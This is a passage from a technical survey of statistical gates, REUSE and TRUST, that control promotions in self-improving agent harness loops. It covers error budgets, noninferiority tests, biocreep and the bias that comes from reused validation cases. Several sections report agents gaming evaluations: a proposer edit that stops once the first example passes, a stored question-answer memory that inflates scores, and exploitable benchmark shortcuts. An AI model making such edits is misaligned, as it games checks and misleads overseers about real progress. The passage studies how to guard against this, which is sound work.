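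The certificate provides evidence of progress without another test set, but it is conservative because it subtracts a margin for error at every promotion. With 2,000 cases, the average certificate was 0.92 points for a true gain of 7.02. With 10,000, it was 2.67 for a gain of 7.19. Sun and colleagues therefore also compared the final system directly with the first, using a separate 5% error budget. This raised the guaranteed gain to 3.10 points with 2,000 cases and 5.33 with 10,000.

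A final test on new cases would give a tighter estimate. Suppose the first and last systems get different results on 15% of 2,000 unused cases, and the last one leads by 7 points. The 95% lower limit would be about 5.6 points, above REUSE's 3.10. The final test would require twice as much test data, and it would not show which promotions were real improvements.

### What the guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that S is an independent random sample from the distribution of tasks that matters. Covertype meets it well if that distribution is the dataset itself, because the researchers drew the test cases from it at random. Agent benchmarks, however, usually consist of tasks chosen because someone could find and check them. If a single quirk of Django's code lets a candidate solve 11 more tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the sign test counts 11 separate wins, even though they share one cause.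 Even a perfect random sample would contain benchmark-wide shortcuts such as LiveMath's recurring option, so REUSE could still promote a harness that exploits one.

S must also not have been used to create the proposer, the development data or the initial system. A public benchmark can break this condition before the first round, because the language model may have read the test cases during training, or developers may have chosen the starting harness because it scored well on them. A stricter error budget gives little protection against remembered answers, because each additional remembered answer halves the p-value if the incumbent gets that case wrong. Wu and colleagues also warn that an error budget cannot repair contaminated test data.

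Finally, the proposer must receive nothing from S except the promotion decisions. Most of the harness loops described earlier break this rule because their proposers read scores or full records of failures. They could follow it by dividing their tasks into a development set for the proposer and a sealed set for the gate, but this would leave fewer tasks for each. The agents that Bertran and colleagues tested did well with yes-or-no feedback, but they had plenty of training data, unlike a loop with a few dozen agent tasks.

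Sun and colleagues suggest that a future version could return more information if it also counted every message the proposer might receive. Even one extra yes-or-no answer per round would multiply the number of possible histories before round 50 by up to 2⁴⁹. After three promotions, this would raise the smallest detectable gain with 10,000 cases from 2.6 points to about 3.7.

Information about the test set S can also pass from one run to the next. Suppose a developer runs the loop, looks at the final score on S, improves the proposer and starts again with the same test and a new 5% budget. The new proposer depends on S through a score the formula did not count. Other teams' published scores on a public benchmark can have the same effect. To keep the guarantee, an operator would need a private test set whose scores stay hidden between runs, and a single error budget for all the runs that use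 it.

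## TRUST: limiting the share of promotions that are bad

REUSE prevents almost all false promotions in a run, but with few test cases it also rejects many useful changes. Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST (Trustworthy Recursive Updates with Statistical Testing), instead allows some bad promotions and limits their expected share of all promotions.

### The false evolution rate

A promotion counts as bad if the candidate's population performance is at least ε below the incumbent's, where ε is a loss that the operator is willing to tolerate. If a run makes R promotions and F of them are bad, the false evolution rate is

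FER = E[F / max(R, 1)],

where the expectation is an average over possible runs. A run with ten promotions, one of them bad, contributes 10% to this average. A run whose only promotion is bad contributes 100%, and a run without promotions contributes zero. TRUST is designed to keep the rate at or below a budget q.

If every run makes 20 promotions and exactly one is bad, the false evolution rate is 5%, even though every run contains an error. When all the candidates are bad, any promotion makes the bad share 100%, so limiting the false evolution rate also limits the chance of making any bad promotion, which is the stricter standard.

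### From "is it better?" to "is it not much worse?"

TRUST requires evidence only that a candidate is less than ε worse than the incumbent, not that it is better, as PACE and REUSE require. Medical researchers call this a noninferiority test. In *Through the looking glass*, Schumi and Wittes (2011) give the example of investigators who might accept a slightly less effective treatment to prevent tuberculosis if it had a simpler dosing schedule.

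The test's null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by at least a set margin. The test can therefore approve a treatment that the same data show to be worse by less than that margin. For example, if the margin is 3 points and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to −1.5, the new treatment is noninferior because the whole interval is above −3, but it is also inferior because the whole interval is below 0.

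The tolerance makes evidence much easier to collect. When the candidate and incumbent get the same result on a case, the tie is evidence that the candidate is not 10 points worse than the incumbent, although it doesn't show which is better. TRUST therefore counts ties in the candidate's favour, while PACE ignores them.

### Random draws from a reused pool

In the experiments, the pool held 200 validation cases. Once the candidate was final, TRUST drew up to 40 of them at random, ran both versions on them and returned them to the pool. On average, about 67% of the pool has been drawn at least once after five rounds and 89% after ten.

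The proposer cannot know which cases will decide the next round, but it receives feedback on earlier ones and may fit its edits to them. TRUST therefore demands better results on cases that have appeared before. Let D be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on one case, and let Y = (1 + D)/2, which puts the difference on a scale from 0 to 1. A candidate that is exactly ε worse has an average Y of (1 − ε)/2. TRUST compares Y with a slightly higher bar,

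u = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ,

where ζ is the probability that the next case has appeared before, and β is the operator's allowance for the bias from reuse. The evidence starts at 1, and each case multiplies it by

1 + η(Y − u)/u,

where η is the size of the bet, as in PACE's betting game. TRUST averages four such games, with bets of 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

The main experiments used ε = 0.10 and β = 0.01. With these settings and pass/fail scores, six wins, no losses and 34 ties on new cases raise the evidence to about 220. If all 40 cases have appeared before, the same results raise it to about 115.

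### A threshold that falls with each promotion

TRUST promotes a candidate when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the error allowed in that round. With equal shares,

α = (q / number of rounds) × (promotions so far + 1).

For a budget of 0.1 over 20 rounds, each round's share is 0.005, so the first candidate needs evidence of 1/0.005 = 200. A candidate that arrives after four promotions may use 0.005 × 5 = 0.025, so it needs evidence of 1/0.025 = 40. On 40 new pass/fail cases, the first candidate would need six wins without a loss, and the later one would need three. If all the cases had appeared before, the first would need eight and the later one five.

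The threshold can fall as promotions accumulate because each bad promotion then makes up a smaller fraction of the total. If a bad promotion follows four others, the run has at least five promotions, so the bad one adds at most one fifth to the final fraction that are bad. Its probability is at most 0.025, so its expected contribution is at most 0.025/5 = 0.005, which is the round's share of the 0.1 limit. Over 20 rounds, these contributions add up to at most 0.1.

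This rule comes from *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Older methods add to the budget after each discovery, but this rule never increases the total, because when tests are related, one false discovery may make the next more likely. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) describes an earlier version that fixes each test's share in advance. ZayxShawn's gate used this kind of control and was too strict, but TRUST's tolerance for small losses makes it more practical.

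### Results on three benchmarks

Gao and colleagues also tested TRUST in their experiments comparing PACE with greedy promotion. The benchmarks were HotpotQA (questions that require several Wikipedia articles), DROP (reading comprehension with counting and arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems), with five runs per setting and 300 separate test cases. The initial harnesses contained planted faults, such as an instruction on HotpotQA to answer every question with the first title in the supplied text.

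The budget q was 0.30, so the theorem guaranteed that, on average, no more than 30% of promotions would lose 10 points or more. The table uses a stricter measure, counting every promotion that did not raise the test score.

| Benchmark and model | Gain, greedy (points) | Gain, PACE (points) | Gain, TRUST (points) | Promotions without improvement, greedy (%) | Promotions without improvement, TRUST (%) |
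|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 64.7 | 10.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.7 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 44.7 | 0 |
| DROP, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 35.3 | 0 |
| DROP, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 15.2 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 37.4 | 0 |
| APPS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.9 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 41.1 | 0 |
| APPS, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 | 50.4 | 6.7 |
| Average | 23.6 | 22.4 | 24.8 | 45.6 | 2.8 |

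The share of promotions that brought no improvement averaged 45.59% under greedy promotion and 2.78% under TRUST. The reported standard errors imply that only two of TRUST's 30 runs contained any such promotion. The largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 4.963 points under greedy promotion and 0.047 under TRUST.

TRUST had the highest average final gain of any gate, at 24.84 points, but it beat greedy promotion by only 1.2 points. If the runs are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance could explain it. Greedy promotion gained more than TRUST in two of the six settings. On DROP with DeepSeek, it led by 4.8 points, or about 1.8 standard errors. On APPS with Qwen, it led by only 1.5 points, but this was more than four standard errors because the results hardly varied between runs.

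The evidence that TRUST gained more than PACE is stronger. TRUST finished ahead in all six settings, by 2.4 points on average, with a standard error of about 1 point. It accepted 11 to 21% of the proposer's real improvements, and in every setting this was a larger share than PACE accepted. PACE made slightly fewer promotions that brought no improvement, averaging 1.1%.

Gao and colleagues' measurements are probably steadier than they would be in normal use, because they switched off random word choice in the agent that solved the tasks and reused stored answers whenever the input was identical. These steps reduce the kind of noise reported in *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where an unchanged agent's score shifted by 5 to 12.5 points over repeated runs on 40 coding tasks.

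### Was control over a whole run too strict?

The other two baselines were versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. One never promoted a candidate, and the other made only three promotions in 30 runs. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that control over a whole run is conservative in practice.

Much of the strictness probably came from the statistical test. Both versions had an error budget of 50% for the whole run, which allowed an error of about 12.5% in the first round. The version that made three promotions used Hoeffding's inequality, which at that error level requires a lead of about 32 points on 40 cases. With pass/fail scores, a sign test would have promoted a candidate with four wins and no losses, a lead of 10 points. The comparison left out REUSE, which uses a sign test and combines several edits before testing them.

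### What each setting changes

Gao and colleagues varied one setting at a time on HotpotQA with DeepSeek.

| Setting | Gain (points) | Promotions without improvement (%) | Largest fall from a peak (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: q = 0.30, ε = 0.10, β = 0.01 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 0.02 |
| q = 0.10 | 6.8 | 0 | 0 |
| q = 0.50 | 11.3 | 18.0 | 1.1 |
| ε = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ε = 0.05 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |
| ε = 0.15 | 11.6 | 57.7 | 5.3 |
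| β = 0 | 11.0 | 23.3 | 1.3 |
| β = 0.03 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 0.05 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |

The loss tolerance ε has the strongest effect. Without it, TRUST promoted nothing. A budget of 0.30 over 30 rounds sets the first threshold at 100. On 40 new pass/fail cases, reaching that threshold would take 11 wins without a loss when ε is zero, but five when ε is 0.10. In these experiments, the tolerance mainly made real improvements easier to detect.

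At ε = 0.15, more than half of the promotions brought no improvement. One likely reason is that useless edits can now pass on ties alone. With equal shares, an edit that changes no results passes after four earlier promotions, even if all 40 cases have appeared before. At ε = 0.10, it would need 18. The theorem may still have held at ε = 0.15, since it limits only promotions that lose at least 15 points.

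The effect of β is less certain. Without the correction, the share of promotions that brought no improvement was 23.3% (standard error 14.5 points). With β = 0.01, it was 10% (standard error 10 points). Five runs are too few to distinguish these results.

### Small losses can add up

A promotion that loses 5 points does not count towards the false evolution rate when the tolerance, ε, is 0.10. Five such promotions in a row would lower the score by 25 points while the rate stayed at zero. TRUST would seldom promote such a candidate on 40 cases, but a larger sample would make promotion more likely. If the candidate and incumbent get different results on a fifth of cases, a candidate that is truly 5 points worse would almost certainly pass with enough cases, because the loss is within the tolerance.

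Medical researchers call this kind of decline biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard of comparison for the next trial. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for diagnostic software. Each update made one accuracy measure 2.5 points worse and another 1.25 points better, and the two measures swapped roles with each update. A gate that compared each update only with the latest version let both measures decline substantially. Gates that compared each update with every previously approved version controlled the decline.

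TRUST compares a candidate only with its immediate predecessor, and its gate has no rule to stop tolerated losses from accumulating. The proof of its lower limit on the final gain subtracts these losses but does not prevent them. An operator could also compare each candidate with the best earlier version.

Harmless promotions can also make the rate look better. Under TRUST, each one enlarges the denominator and lowers the threshold for the next candidate. Feng and colleagues point out that a developer could inflate the number of approvals by switching between two equally acceptable versions, so they divide bad approvals by the number of proven improvements rather than by all approvals.

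An example that Gao and colleagues use to criticise greedy promotion shows how much the tolerance allows. On APPS, the proposer told the model to finish once its program passed the first example in the problem. The score on 40 validation cases rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, with four wins and two losses, and the greedy gate accepted the change. On the 300 test cases, the score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. This 8-point loss is smaller than ε, so TRUST would not have counted the promotion as bad. TRUST would probably still have rejected it, because the validation results amount to evidence of only about 4 by the end of the test, and the threshold after three promotions would have been 25.

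### What β has to cover

The guarantee assumes that a bad candidate's expected Y on reused cases is at most (1 − ε)/2 + β. Y halves the difference in scores, so a β of 0.01 corresponds to 2 points. A candidate that is truly 10 points worse must therefore score at least 8 points worse, on average, on reused cases.

Nobody can observe this bias directly, because it depends on the candidate's true performance. An operator could compare results on used and unused cases, but with 20 of each, the difference would have a standard error of about 14 points if the two versions disagree on a fifth of cases. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 4,000 cases of each kind. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to find the right β from data.

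One type of edit in the harness could break the assumption. It adds up to three past cases to the agent's memory, and a stored case can include the question and its correct answer. In the second round, 40 cases have appeared. If the incumbent failed three of them and the candidate has stored their answers, the candidate's average score on those 40 could rise by 7.5 points without any general improvement, while the default β allows for only 2 points.

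Gao and colleagues also ran a stress test in which they used the same 20 cases to guide proposals and decide promotions. After ten rounds, the validation score had risen by 24.4 points, while the score on 100 test cases was 2.2 points below its starting value. One accepted edit stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix album together with its answer. The agent answered that question correctly when it came up again, but it also retrieved this memory for other questions containing the word "album", which left less room for relevant articles. The edit lowered the score on 13 test questions and improved none.

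The stress test shows that this kind of harness can overfit severely when it reuses cases. The gap of more than 26 points built up over ten rounds, so it does not measure the bias in a single comparison, and a pool of 200 cases should reduce the problem. Because the test used greedy promotion, it does not show whether TRUST would have rejected the harmful edits.

*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) proves that drawing a random sample for each test is enough to keep results on a reused dataset representative, provided each test returns one of only a few possible answers. If the gate returned only "accept" or "reject", 30 tests of 40 cases each would need a pool of about 40 × √(30 × 2), or 310 cases, apart from a constant factor, compared with 1,200 if every test used new cases. TRUST's pool is smaller than 310, and its proposer receives far more than a yes-or-no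 answer, so this result does not justify a β of 0.01.

The theory also assumes that the tasks come from the same distribution throughout the run. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual methods for controlling errors across a series of tests lose their guarantee when the data change over time.

### A language model that divides the budget

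TRUST can vary the share of the budget each round gets. Before each test, a language model reads the proposed edit and the results of earlier rounds, then raises or lowers the round's share within fixed limits. In the example with a budget of 0.1 over 20 rounds, doubling the first share would lower the first threshold from 200 to 100. The remaining 0.09 would have to cover 19 rounds, so if the first candidate failed, the second would need evidence of about 211.

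The guarantee holds even if the model's judgement is wrong, because the model sets the share of the budget to use before TRUST draws the test cases, and it cannot use more than remains. Poor judgement can still waste the budget on weak candidates or make the test too strict for a good candidate to pass.

It is uncertain whether using a language model to set the shares helps. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, the average final score was 44.9% with the language model and 43.8% with equal shares, and each average had a standard error of more than 1 point. One run accounts for more than half of the difference. In that run's second round, the proposer suggested an edit to break complex questions into parts, but kept the faulty instruction to answer with the first title. The language model recommended a very small share, so TRUST rejected the edit, while the version with equal shares accepted it on the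 same evidence. The edit would have improved the agent, but TRUST later found a larger improvement and finished at 47.2%, compared with 44.0% for the version with equal shares.
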